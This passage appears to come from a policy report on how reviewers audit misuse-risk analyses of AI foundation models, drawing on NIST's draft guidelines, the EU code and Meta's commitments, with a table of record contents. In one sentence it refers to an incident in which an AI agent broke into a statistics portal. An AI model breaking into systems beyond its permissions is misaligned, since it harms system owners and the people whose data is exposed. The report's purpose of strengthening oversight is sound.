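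NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* is also still a draft. Comments on the second version were due by 15 March 2025, and the latest step listed in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* is the processing of those comments. Even so, a reviewer can use the draft as a checklist, because it lists the documents that should exist for each practice. One of the most useful is a comparison of past risk predictions with what happened after release, which few panels would produce unprompted.

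### What a reviewer should look for

An analysis that is sound at release can be wrong a few months later. The EU code has companies run lighter tests at set trigger points, which they can define by factors such as time, training compute, user access or what the model can affect. Meta promises to update its published risk report if a model is involved in a major incident or gains new affordances, such as when a model available only in Meta's products becomes free to download.

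When an incident falls outside the map, the panel should ask why it missed that pathway as well as adding it. After the Medicare breach, a panel that only added "agent breaks into a statistics portal" to its list could still miss the next case. If it had overlooked the breach because every pathway on its map began with someone who wanted to do harm, it would also need to consider pathways that begin without harmful intent.

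| Part of the record | What a sound record contains | What its absence suggests | What should reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathways | All pathways considered, with dated reasons for each rejection | The developer tested whatever was easiest to test | An incident or near miss outside the map |
| Actor | Skills, money, time and access; for an AI system, its task and permissions | The test may not represent any real attacker, or may overlook AI as actor | A new group of users, free downloads, or new tools and permissions |
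| Baseline | What attackers can already do without this model, including with rival models | Nobody can tell how much uplift the model provides | A rival release, a new criminal service or a change in defences |
| Expert estimates | Each expert's final answer and reasons, with conflicts of interest | An average may be hiding a serious disagreement | Evidence that settles a point on which the experts disagreed |
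| Test | The stage it represents, the tools allowed, the number of runs and the effort testers made | A low score may reflect a weak test | A new model, a better way of using the old one, or scores near the maximum |
| Decision rule | A threshold set before the test, a margin of safety and a named person who decides | The developer may have chosen the threshold to fit the result | Any change to the threshold, or a result close to it |
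| Safeguards | How long skilled testers needed to get around them, and which attacks they didn't try | Refusal rates may be the only evidence | A newly published way around them, or the removal of a safeguard |
| Follow-up | Earlier predictions compared with observed use and harm | The developer has no way of learning whether its estimates are any good | Misuse that is much more or less common than predicted |
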